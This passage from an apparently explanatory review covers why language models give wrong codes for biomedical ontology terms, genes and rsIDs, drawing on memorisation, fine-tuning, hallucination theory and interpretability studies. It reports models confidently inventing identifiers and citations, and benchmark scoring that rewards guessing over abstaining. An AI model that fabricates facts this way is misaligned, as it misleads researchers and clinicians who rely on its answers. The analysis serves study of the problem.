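Most of the wrong answers were real codes that belonged to something else. Only 8% of GPT-4's wrong GO answers and 30% of its wrong ICD-10 answers were codes that do not exist, so checking that a code exists would miss most of these errors. GPT-4 also reused codes, giving only 12,308 different ones for the 42,854 GO labels. The three weaker models tended to reuse the GO codes that appear most often on the web, much as models often name famous cities as birthplaces.

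### Which features of a term predict success

*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested nine possible predictors of these failures on 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms. Four concerned exposure: PubMed Central hits for the term, hits for its code, how often curators had used the term to annotate a disease or protein, and whether they had ever used it. The other five were the term's length, its depth in the ontology, whether it had narrower terms, the variety of characters in its code, and whether the code's digits began with 000.

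GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of HPO terms and 17.8% of GO terms, and Llama 3.1 405B did so for 9.3% and 16.7%. For both models, the strongest predictors of a correct code were generally the number of annotations, the number of hits for the code, and the absence of any annotation. The number of hits for the term, the term's length, and its place in the ontology mattered much less.

The researchers treat the number of annotations as a measure of exposure to the code, because annotation files list codes. This measure is less direct than a count of hits, since common symptoms also receive more annotations. But hits for the term did not predict success, as they should have if how well known a symptom is were enough to explain it.

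Curators had never used 40% of the HPO terms or 54% of the GO terms in annotations. Hier and colleagues call these unused areas "ontology deserts", and the models gave the right code for only 0.3% of the HPO terms and 0.4% of the GO terms in them. The deserts probably explain why GPT-4o scored so much lower on GO than the 33% that Do and colleagues reported for GPT-4. About 1,830 of the 4,023 GO terms had annotations, close to the 1,839 terms in the earlier test. GPT-4o gave about 720 correct codes on the longer list, compared with GPT-4's 599 on the shorter one. The extra terms mostly added errors, so a model's accuracy on a benchmark depends heavily on how many unused codes the benchmark includes.

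Unexpectedly, both models did better on codes that begin with 000 in HPO, even after the analysis allowed for the other features, but not in GO. Hier and colleagues suggest that the tokeniser splits these codes into predictable pieces. However, GO codes also have seven digits and are split in the same way, so the effect should have appeared there too. Another possibility is that a model unsure of an HPO code starts with 000 by default, because a third of HPO codes do. Its guesses could then be right only for codes that begin with 000. Only 16% of the GO codes do, so this default would help less there.

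All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may have memorized more codes. In practice, retrieval avoids most of the problem. In *Balanced Benchmarking of Zero-Shot and RAG Approaches for Biomedical Term Normalization*, Do, Obafemi-Ajayi and Hier (2025) found that retrieval consistently beat the models' own recall, with the largest advantage on rarely mentioned terms.

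### The same genes under two kinds of code

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) gives every human gene a symbol and a number. The gene for tumour protein p53 is TP53 and also HGNC:11998. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi compared the readable symbol with the opaque number for the same genes in *From memorization to generalization* (2026). GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 98.7% of gene names but the right HGNC number for only 8.5%.

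The comparison uses a symbol and a number for the same gene, but the numbers are rarer as well as more opaque. In the main sample of 600 genes, the symbols averaged 9,309 hits in PubMed Central and the numbers averaged 1. Either rarity or opacity could explain the gap.

The same study also tested models on going from code to term, as when a user asks what an rsID means, and this direction was harder. GPT-4o named the right term for 17% of GO codes, against 33% in the other direction. It named the right term for none of the HPO codes and the right gene for 0.3% of HGNC numbers. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that writers usually put the term first, as in "ataxia (HP:0001251)", so a model learns to predict the code from the term but not the reverse. Other researchers have called this the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".

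Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which required the exact term, so a synonym counted as wrong. The handicap could also be smaller for rsIDs, because authors often write the rsID first and then name the gene it is in.

### What a model learns when researchers teach it the codes

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Pericharla and colleagues used it to teach Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, 600 pairs of terms and codes from each system. They wrote each pair as five differently worded questions and trained the model on the set 20 times, so it saw every pair 100 times. They then tested it on these pairs and on 600 others withheld from training. The last two columns show the share of pairs that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

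| Task | Correct before fine-tuning | Newly correct, taught pairs | Newly correct, withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPO term to code | 0.5% | 20.7% | 0.2% |
| GO term to code | 1.0% | 42.8% | 1.2% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| Symbol to gene name | 45.8% | 50.5% | 24.7% |

The model memorised some of the HPO and GO codes it was taught, but this did not help it with other codes. Learning that the code for tremor is HP:0001337 provides no information about the code for another symptom. With gene symbols, the model also improved on pairs it had not been taught.

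An earlier version of the study, *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025), used protein names and only 200 taught pairs per system. When going from gene symbol to protein name, the model newly got 13.9% of withheld pairs right but lost 6.0% that it had previously got right, a net gain of about 8 percentage points. In the other direction, it gained 7.0% and lost 4.6%, a net gain of about 2 points. For HPO and GO, it newly got less than 1% of withheld pairs right.

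The two versions differ widely on memorisation. In the earlier one, the model learned 77% of the taught GO codes and 2.5% of the HPO codes, compared with 43% and 21% in the later one. The samples of terms differed, so neither pair of figures is a reliable estimate for the whole ontology. In both versions, however, only gene symbols brought substantial gains on withheld pairs.

Fine-tuning may have improved results on symbols by making the model better at working out a symbol from a name, as a person might derive SOD1 from "superoxide dismutase 1". Or the model may already have learned the pair from its original training text, and fine-tuning made it better at producing the answer. Pericharla and colleagues favour the second explanation, and think the link in meaning between names and symbols helped. Neither process would work for an opaque code that the model has never read.

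The researchers looked for this link between names and codes in the model's embeddings, the vectors it forms for pieces of text. They averaged the vectors for each name and each code, and measured how similar matching pairs were on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In the 2025 version, protein names had an average similarity of 0.54 with their own gene symbols and 0.48 with other symbols. For HPO and GO, a term was no more similar to its own code than to any other.

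The difference of 0.06 is small, and the 2026 version describes lexicalisation as a contributing factor rather than a dominant one. Some of the similarity may come from spelling, since "tumor protein p53" and TP53 share characters. The result still supports the view that the model treats gene symbols, but not HPO and GO codes, as similar to the words they stand for.

*Prior Knowledge Shapes Success* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could learn all 18,988 HPO terms through fine-tuning. It again used five wordings but only three passes, so the model saw each pair 15 times. Accuracy on 799 terms from neurologists' notes rose from 4.0% to 14.8%. The model improved most on terms for which it already got one or two of the three digit tokens right, and did not improve significantly where it got none.

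A model can memorise opaque codes, but it may need to see each one many times. The same paper cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model of similar size learned HPO codes almost perfectly after 99 passes.

### Does opacity matter once rarity is held fixed?

None of these studies holds rarity fixed while changing only opacity. Each design answers a different question.

| Design | What varies | What it can show |
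|---|---|---|
| Frequent and rare codes within HPO or GO | Rarity | The effect of rarity among opaque codes |
| Gene symbols and HGNC numbers for the same genes | Rarity and opacity | Their combined effect |
| Fine-tuning with equal repetition | Opacity and earlier exposure | How well new training adds to what the model already knows |
| Withheld pairs after fine-tuning | Opacity and earlier exposure | Whether the model can answer without being taught the pair |

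Fine-tuning a model on each identifier the same number of times comes closest to a fair test. Llama learned about 95% of the taught gene symbols that it got wrong at first, compared with about 1% of the HGNC numbers. But the newly learned symbols averaged nearly 2,800 hits in PubMed Central, so the model had probably read most of them before. Earlier exposure matters among opaque codes too. The model learned twice as many GO codes as HPO codes from the same amount of teaching, and the GO codes averaged about nine times as many hits.

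Opacity adds little difficulty for codes that appear very often, since GPT-4 recalled some groups of GO codes perfectly. It must matter for codes that never appeared in a model's training data, because the model can't make an informed guess from an opaque code as it could from a readable name. Between these extremes, nobody has shown how many more examples a model needs to learn an opaque code than a readable name.

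Researchers could first use existing data to compare GO codes with gene symbols that have the same number of hits. This comparison would be imperfect, because an article about a gene may repeat its symbol dozens of times, while a GO code may appear once in a table. Genes with provisional names ("LOC" and a number) would allow a comparison within gene symbols, but these genes are usually little studied as well.

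A cleaner experiment would use invented genes. Researchers could randomly assign half of them symbols derived from their names and the other half random numbers. They would then put each code into the same number of training documents, such as 1, 10 or 100, and train a model on them. The codes would be new to the model, so a difference in recall between the two groups would measure the effect of opacity. Asking about invented genes left out of the documents would show how much of the readable symbols' advantage came from guessing.

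## Why does a model guess instead of saying that it does not know?

A model lacks facts about a random rsID because the identifier is rare and opaque. It states one anyway partly because it learns to imitate text whose writers rarely mention a variant just to say that they know nothing about it. Later training can teach the model to say that it does not know, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for that answer.

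### Facts that follow no rule

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Systematic facts follow from rules, so anyone who knows arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers compared. No rule determines an arbitrary fact, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Which gene an rsID belongs to is almost purely arbitrary, but a variant's position in the protein is systematic, because a reader can calculate it from the DNA-level HGVS name.

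Kalai and Vempala asked how often a model would make false statements about arbitrary facts even if its training text contained no errors. The answer depends on how many facts the text leaves out. Nobody can count those directly, but they can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method I. J. Good published in 1953 that built on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a small training set has ten examples, each giving the gene of one variant. Five are about rs671, two are about rs334, and three are about other variants that appear once each. If we remove one example at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that its variant doesn't appear in the other nine, because only three examples are about variants that appear once. We can therefore estimate that about 30% of further examples from the same source would be about a variant that isn't in the training set.

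This 30% is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. Three of the five variants in the toy set appear only once, but the rate is 0.3 rather than 0.6 because the denominator is the number of examples, not the number of variants.

When a question falls in the missing 30%, the model has no basis for choosing one gene over another. It could avoid an error by answering that it does not know. But a model that has only learned to predict text gives that answer about as often as that answer appears in its training text, which is almost never.

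### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended this argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It did so by comparing the task of generating true statements with the task of telling true statements from false ones.

Imagine a list in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The second task, which the researchers call Is-It-Valid, is to label each statement as valid or as an error. Any language model can do this if someone applies a cut-off to its probabilities. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. The rule is to accept a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. The two error rates are then related as follows:

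err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of the list that it mislabels, and δ measures miscalibration. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the model accepts 30% of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 30% of its output.

Suppose the model also rejects 20% of the true statements, because their probabilities fall below the cut-off. If it is well calibrated, about 20% of its output also falls below the cut-off. Nearly all of that 20% must be false, because there are few true statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates falsehoods at least about 50% of the time. Its labelling error is only 25%, because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the list.

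A model can't reliably generate true statements that it can't distinguish from false ones. If a genetic variant is absent from the training text, the model has no basis for distinguishing the true statement about its chromosome from the 23 false ones.

### The singleton-rate bound

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turned this relation into a bound that depends on the singleton rate. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of equally likely options, independently of the answers to other questions. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training a model on such data then gives

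err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The share of the model's replies that are false, when questions come up as often as they do in training |
| sr | The singleton rate, leaving out examples in which the training text itself abstains |
| min\|E\| | The number of possible wrong answers, taken from the question that has the fewest |
| N | The number of training examples |
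| ln N | The natural logarithm of N |
| δ | The gap between how often the model's own replies, and the replies in the training data, have a model probability above 1/min\|E\| |

The 2 in the second term is the number of valid replies to each question (the correct answer and "I don't know"). The third term accounts for random variation in which examples the training set contains, and it shrinks as the set grows.

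Suppose a training set has 100 million examples about variants (N = 10^8) and a singleton rate of 0.6. The natural logarithm of 10^8 is about 18.4, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 0.015. The second term depends on the question.

| Question about a variant | Wrong answers | Second term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene is it in? | About 20,000 | 0.0001 | 0.585 − δ |
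| Which chromosome is it on? | 23 | 0.087 | 0.50 − δ |
| Which DNA letter does the reference genome have there? | 3 | 0.667 | None (the result is below zero) |

A well-calibrated model trained on these data would therefore give wrong answers to at least half of the chromosome questions and more than 58% of the gene questions. The bound is useless for the DNA letter questions, because a guess is right too often.

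Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, which is 0.576 for the chromosome question. The lowest error rate that a calibrated model can reach on that question is therefore between 0.50 and 0.58, so the lower bound is not far from the best possible. The lower bound is only useful for a large training set. With 10,000 examples, its third term alone would be 0.90, and it would not rule out any error rate.

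### Why calibration forces errors

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The δ in the bound measures the mismatch at only one cut-off, so requiring δ to be small is weaker than requiring full calibration. In the chromosome example, the cut-off is 1/23. If the model gives a probability above 1/23 to 90% of its own replies, but to only 70% of the replies in the training data, then δ is 0.2 and the model is overconfident.

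Early training tends to remove such gaps, because an overconfident model could make the training text more probable by scaling down the probabilities of all its confident answers by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor. The slope must be close to zero if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss.

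Their evidence from a real model is a published chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, and less so after reinforcement learning. The questions test choice among four options rather than free recall, but the result agrees with the theory about which stage produces calibration.

The bound allows a model to make no errors by always replying "I don't know". If 1% of the training examples abstain, such a model has a δ of 0.99, which makes the lower bound negative. The bound also allows zero errors from a model that answers from a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise abstains. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. The chatbots that people use have all had further training, so the bound explains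 how their guessing starts but sets no minimum on how often they guess.

### What else the bound leaves out

The bound's error rate assumes that each question comes up as often as it did in training. In text about genetics, many questions concern rs671 and a few hundred other famous variants. A researcher who draws rsIDs uniformly at random from dbSNP, or takes them from a genotyping chip, gets a very different mix. Even if all 100 million examples in the invented training set were about different variants, they would cover only 9% of dbSNP's 1.1 billion, so at least 91% of randomly drawn rsIDs would be new to the model. If it answered the gene question for all of these, it would get nearly all of them wrong, far more than the 58.5% in the table.

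The unavoidable errors come from questions that never appeared in the training data. The number of singletons indicates how much is missing, but the bound does not imply that a model gets the singletons wrong. Real models also fail on facts they have read once or even many times, as Kandpal and colleagues' results for BLOOM show. Limits on what a model can store or retrieve add these errors to the statistical minimum.

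Kalai and Vempala similarly argue that the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because most published articles appear many times on the web, in citations, indexes and authors' own pages. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. The theory fits variants that appear in one supplementary table much better than it fits articles.

Genetic facts also don't quite fit the assumption that answers are equally likely and independent. Chromosome 1 holds more variants than chromosome 21, and laboratories sometimes submit neighbouring variants together. A model could use such patterns to guess slightly better than the theory allows, but they would help very little in naming one gene out of 20,000.

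The theory also assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Both assumptions make the model's task easier, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions don't hold. They restated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), where they explain that errors at this stage are unavoidable for one-off details but not for recurring patterns such as grammar.

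### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Direct tests use small models because nobody can retrain a commercial chatbot with a different singleton rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. They trained the models on film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often facts repeated, they varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. As it increased, the share of false facts in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

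The slope of one half is compatible with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. However, the singleton rate alone overstates how often these models were wrong. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied with the type of model and the data, and they treat the bound as a guide to direction rather than a formula for predicting error rates.

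They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. To test the role of calibration, they deliberately upset it by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In T5-small, this cut the rate of false statements by about 40% without changing the singleton rate. The model became overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it produced more of what it had learned well and less of what was uncertain.

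For GPT-2, the same late repetition increased false statements. Only repetition at the start of training reduced them, by 8% to 10%. Today's chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure is a poor estimate of how much they would gain.

Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that their models generated freely, so the models could keep to people they had learned about. When the researchers instead named a person and asked for the birthday, the late repetition left accuracy about the same. This difference matters even more for rare identifiers, because a model asked about a particular rsID can't switch to a more familiar variant. Making the model more confident about a few variants would not give it any information about the others.

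### Whether more training text would remove the problem

The bound will probably still matter as training sets grow, because singletons persist. Word frequencies, and probably the frequencies of facts, follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and very many are rare. Kalai and Vempala note that in such data a constant share of items often appears exactly once, however large the sample becomes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses the mathematics of power laws to reach a similar conclusion, that larger training sets keep introducing items that appear only once. In genetics, laboratories also continue to submit new variants.

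Under the weakest assumptions in Kalai and Vempala's original proof, the bound contained a term that grew with the amount of training text, so with enough text the bound became uninformative. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed this limitation by using a simpler quantity, the model's innovation rate, which is the probability it gives to statements that do not appear in its training text. They proved that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, however much text it has read and whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements, for instance by abstaining or by repeating what it has read.

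Their proof keeps the earlier work's strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, no model could make a discovery. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that existing knowledge makes plausible but does not settle. If the statements a model proposes from this frontier have an average probability γ of being true, the model produces γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood, or one per falsehood at γ = 0.5.

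The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and DNA changes that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct proposals, so singletons can be useful in training data even though they are linked to hallucination.

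This benefit depends on structure that connects known cases to new ones. DNA sequences and chemical formulas have such structure, so a model that speculates about a DNA sequence may be doing useful science. But rs numbers have almost none, so a guess based on an unseen rsID alone is almost certainly wrong. If all 20,001 genes are equally likely, the model will make, on average, one correct guess for every 20,000 false ones.

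### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on ratings or automatic checks of its replies. This post-training can teach a model to abstain, as GPT-4 often did on Sun and colleagues' questions about unpopular subjects. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores its models also encourages guessing, which works against post-training.

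Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and it scores better on average whenever it has some chance of being right. Suppose a test asks for the chromosome of each of 1,000 rsIDs, none of which appeared in the model's training data. A model that always answers "I don't know" scores zero, while one that picks one of 24 chromosomes at random each time can expect about 42 points. About 958 of its answers would be false, but they would not lower its score.

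OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a wild guess might be right but a blank earns nothing. It adds that evaluations cause hallucinations indirectly, because developers keep the training methods that raise their scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Judging by its instructions, an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement.

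In their view, adding a few tests for hallucination would not change this, because a model that admits it does not know would still score lower on all the other tests. Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know" when a search finds nothing useful.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.9. A correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

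The penalty has this form because it makes t the break-even point. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, so the condition simplifies to p > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. Abstaining always scores 0.

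| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Random chromosome guess (p = 1/24) | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.92 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.83 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.58 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. Even with the mildest penalty, random guessing about an unfamiliar rsID loses points on average, while a model that is 95% sure about rs671 should answer in every row.

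Some tests already deduct points for errors. GeneTuring's one-point deduction corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 if a correct answer earns one point. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the threshold. Otherwise, a model has to guess how cautious to be, because the best level of caution differs from test to test. With a stated threshold, a single model can do well on all of them. Researchers could also check whether the model adjusts its behaviour correctly when the threshold changes.

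The scheme's penalty removes a reason to guess, but how well it works depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95% confident in an invented gene will still answer at t = 0.9.

### Does post-training really reward fabrication?

The statistical part of the theory is a proof, but the claim about incentives is a hypothesis about how developers train models. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this hypothesis on conceptual grounds. The paper argues that a transformer only computes the next token, so it has no mechanism for withholding an answer and cannot prefer guessing to abstaining.

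A model must always output something, and "I don't know" is one of its options. Training can make that sequence of tokens more or less probable, like any other. GPT-4's behaviour on unpopular subjects shows that models do produce it selectively. The experiments described below suggest that some models have an internal mechanism for this.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive account on invented references. Naboulsi gave twelve versions of open models, some taken right after pretraining and others from later stages of training, 900 questions covering legal cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions asked for well-known works, a third for real works with few citations, and a third for works that do not exist. Naboulsi registered the predictions before running any of the models.

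Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models first tested, a difference in effect of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

These findings fit the idea that post-training teaches models to produce whatever looks like a good answer. Naboulsi also trained a small scoring model on surface features, such as the number of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

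However, the most specific prediction failed. If training had taught the models to fabricate when doing so was rewarded, fabrication should have risen most on the questions where the incentive was strongest, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply citations when a user asks for them, even ones they do not know. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a proper test would have to change the reward during training. The safest reading is that post-training can increase fabrication as well as reduce it, and that asking for a specific item, as in "Which gene is rs12345 in?", is part of the cause.

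### How a model recognises a name it knows

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign of whether it knows the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into combinations of simpler patterns called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone.

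The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that were active almost only for known subjects or almost only for unknown ones. Some worked across all four types of subject, and the clearest were in the middle layers. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

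These features affect whether the model declines to answer. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

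The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training repurposed an existing representation of familiarity. This helps to explain how a base model can guess freely even when it already represents a name as unfamiliar. Familiarity also affects recall, because the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a subject attend less to its name when the unknown-entity feature is strong.

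The signal is far from perfect. When the researchers asked the models whether they were sure they knew an unknown subject, the models still leaned towards yes. The researchers also found a separate feature, in an earlier Gemma chat model, that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, but the model had not used this information to abstain.

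Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 chatbot from Anthropic, suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Its "can't answer" features seem to become active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics then suppress them. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar-name features are strongly active and the model answers basketball. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppresses the default, so the model apologises and declines. Artificially activating the familiar-name features makes it name a sport at random, such as chess.

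The same model guesses when the text it sees is not formatted as a conversation. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball". The statistical theory predicts this behavior for a model that is completing text, and the result suggests that declining by default is part of the assistant role.

The default of declining to answer fails when the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Recognising his name had switched off the default. The familiar-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. For a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

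This account covers only part of the mechanism. The artificial changes had to be very strong to have an effect, and some did not work as expected. For instance, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Other models may be organised differently.

### Whether a random rsID could seem familiar

The Karpathy error suggests how a model might invent facts about identifiers. In training text about genetics, "rs" followed by digits appears many times, usually next to a gene and a disease. The format could activate features for a familiar topic, switch off the model's default of declining to answer, and leave it to name whichever gene seems most likely. The individual digits would do little to prevent this, since they are made up of common tokens that many rsIDs share.

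This is an inference, because the experiments on Gemma and Claude used people, films, cities, songs and papers, not database codes. Some of their results also count against it. Gemma's features distinguished "Michael Jordan" from a misspelling with one extra letter, so a familiar pattern is not always enough to make a model treat a name as known. A model might likewise have learned to treat most rsIDs as unknown.

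Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring the known-entity features on rs671, random rsIDs, rsIDs that dbSNP has never issued, and equally unfamiliar codes with an invented prefix. If the rsID format alone activates the features, they should be more active on the unissued rsIDs than on the invented codes, and suppressing them should make the model decline to answer. If the unissued rsIDs activate the features no more than the invented codes do and the model still answers, something else must be the cause, perhaps the wording of the question or a tendency to supply whatever a user requests.

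## How often do models invent facts about variants, genes and other coded records?

In tests on genetic data, the share of wrong answers ranges from almost none to 99%. Much of this spread comes from differences in test design. Models do far worse when they must read or write an opaque code than when they work with names. Results also differ greatly between a random sample of records and a few well-known ones.

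### GeneTuring's 48,000 answers

Shang and colleagues built GeneTuring from 16 tasks with 100 questions each. In some tasks, the model gets a name or code and has to give a matching fact, such as the official symbol for a gene's alias or the chromosome for an rsID. In others, it has to say what a group of genes does or which species a stretch of DNA comes from. The researchers tested ten systems, collected three answers per question from each, and scored all 48,000 answers by hand.

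They reported errors, abstentions and correct answers separately. The hallucination and abstention rates cover only the questions that the model understood, while accuracy is the share of all questions that received a fully or partly correct answer. Two older models trained on biomedical papers, BioGPT and BioMedLM, often misunderstood the question, but these failures don't count as hallucinations.

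The hallucination rate misses some false statements because it counts only answers that scored zero. On questions asking which genes are related to a disease, the score was the share of the correct genes that the model named, with no deduction for extra ones, so an answer with one correct gene and five incorrect ones would not count as a hallucination.

The researchers used the 2024 versions of GPT-4o (May), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) and GPT-3.5 (January). They also built SeqSnap, which connects GPT-4o to NCBI's databases. The table compares three of the systems on the tasks that start from an opaque code.

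| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with web access | SeqSnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembl ID to gene symbol | 99% wrong | 99% right | High error rate |
| rsID to chromosome | Almost all wrong | Little change | All right |
| rsID to gene | Poor | Little change | All right |

With 100 questions per task, the rates are uncertain by a few percentage points. If a model gets 99 of 100 random Ensembl IDs wrong, its error rate over all such IDs is probably at least 95%.

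GPT-4o answered nearly all the Ensembl questions correctly once it could search the web, so it could interpret them. Its errors without search came from not having memorized which symbol belongs to which ID. It rarely declined to answer, and abstention on this task was low in general.

Models abstained much more often when the question gave them raw DNA. Gemini Advanced, for example, replied that it could not determine the organism from such a short sequence. Models may abstain more on DNA because few texts follow a DNA sequence with the name of a species, whereas writers usually put an Ensembl ID next to a gene symbol, which makes a symbol the natural continuation.

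### Why web access helped with genes but not with SNPs

Many web pages list an Ensembl ID beside its gene symbol, so an ordinary search finds the answer. The chromosome of a random rsID may appear only in its dbSNP record. SeqSnap's perfect score confirms that any system that queried the database could get this record, so GPT-4o with web access must have failed to find the right page or misread it. The study did not test which happened, but search engines may not index a billion nearly identical records, or ChatGPT may not have opened the record.

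Besides web access, the two setups also differed in how the researchers used the model. They ran GPT-4o alone through OpenAI's API, in a dated version, but ran GPT-4o with web access through the ChatGPT website. These differences are unlikely to explain a change from 1% to 99% on Ensembl IDs, but they could contribute to smaller gaps.

SeqSnap first uses GPT-4o to sort the user's question into a category. It then sends a matching request to NCBI, such as a lookup in the SNP database for a question about an rsID. Finally, GPT-4o turns the returned record into a readable answer, so the model never needs to recall the variant from memory.

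This design also explains why SeqSnap had a high error rate on Ensembl IDs even though it answered every SNP question correctly. The paper describes requests for aligning DNA, looking up SNPs and fetching a sequence by its coordinates, but none for converting an Ensembl ID. Without a suitable request, the system probably relied on GPT-4o's memory. A database connection therefore protects against errors only on the kinds of question its builders planned for.

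### What a random sample of SNPs measures

Lee and colleagues object that GeneTuring's random SNPs reveal little about a model's knowledge of familiar variants, and some arithmetic supports them. In 83% of cases, a random sample of 100 rsIDs would contain none of the variants that PubTator finds in the literature. Even with LitVar's much larger index, a quarter of such samples would contain none. GeneTuring's SNP location task could therefore hardly distinguish a model that had learned the whole literature from one that had learned none of it.

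Lee and colleagues used the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o as GeneTuring but got very different results. When they asked it to suggest fifteen SNPs that would help predict a person's ancestry, it usually included rs671 and rs2814778, which is very common in people of African ancestry and rare in most others. They also compared what several models wrote about rs671, and only the small Llama 2 7B hallucinated. Because both studies used the same version of GPT-4o, the choice of variants probably explains most of the difference.

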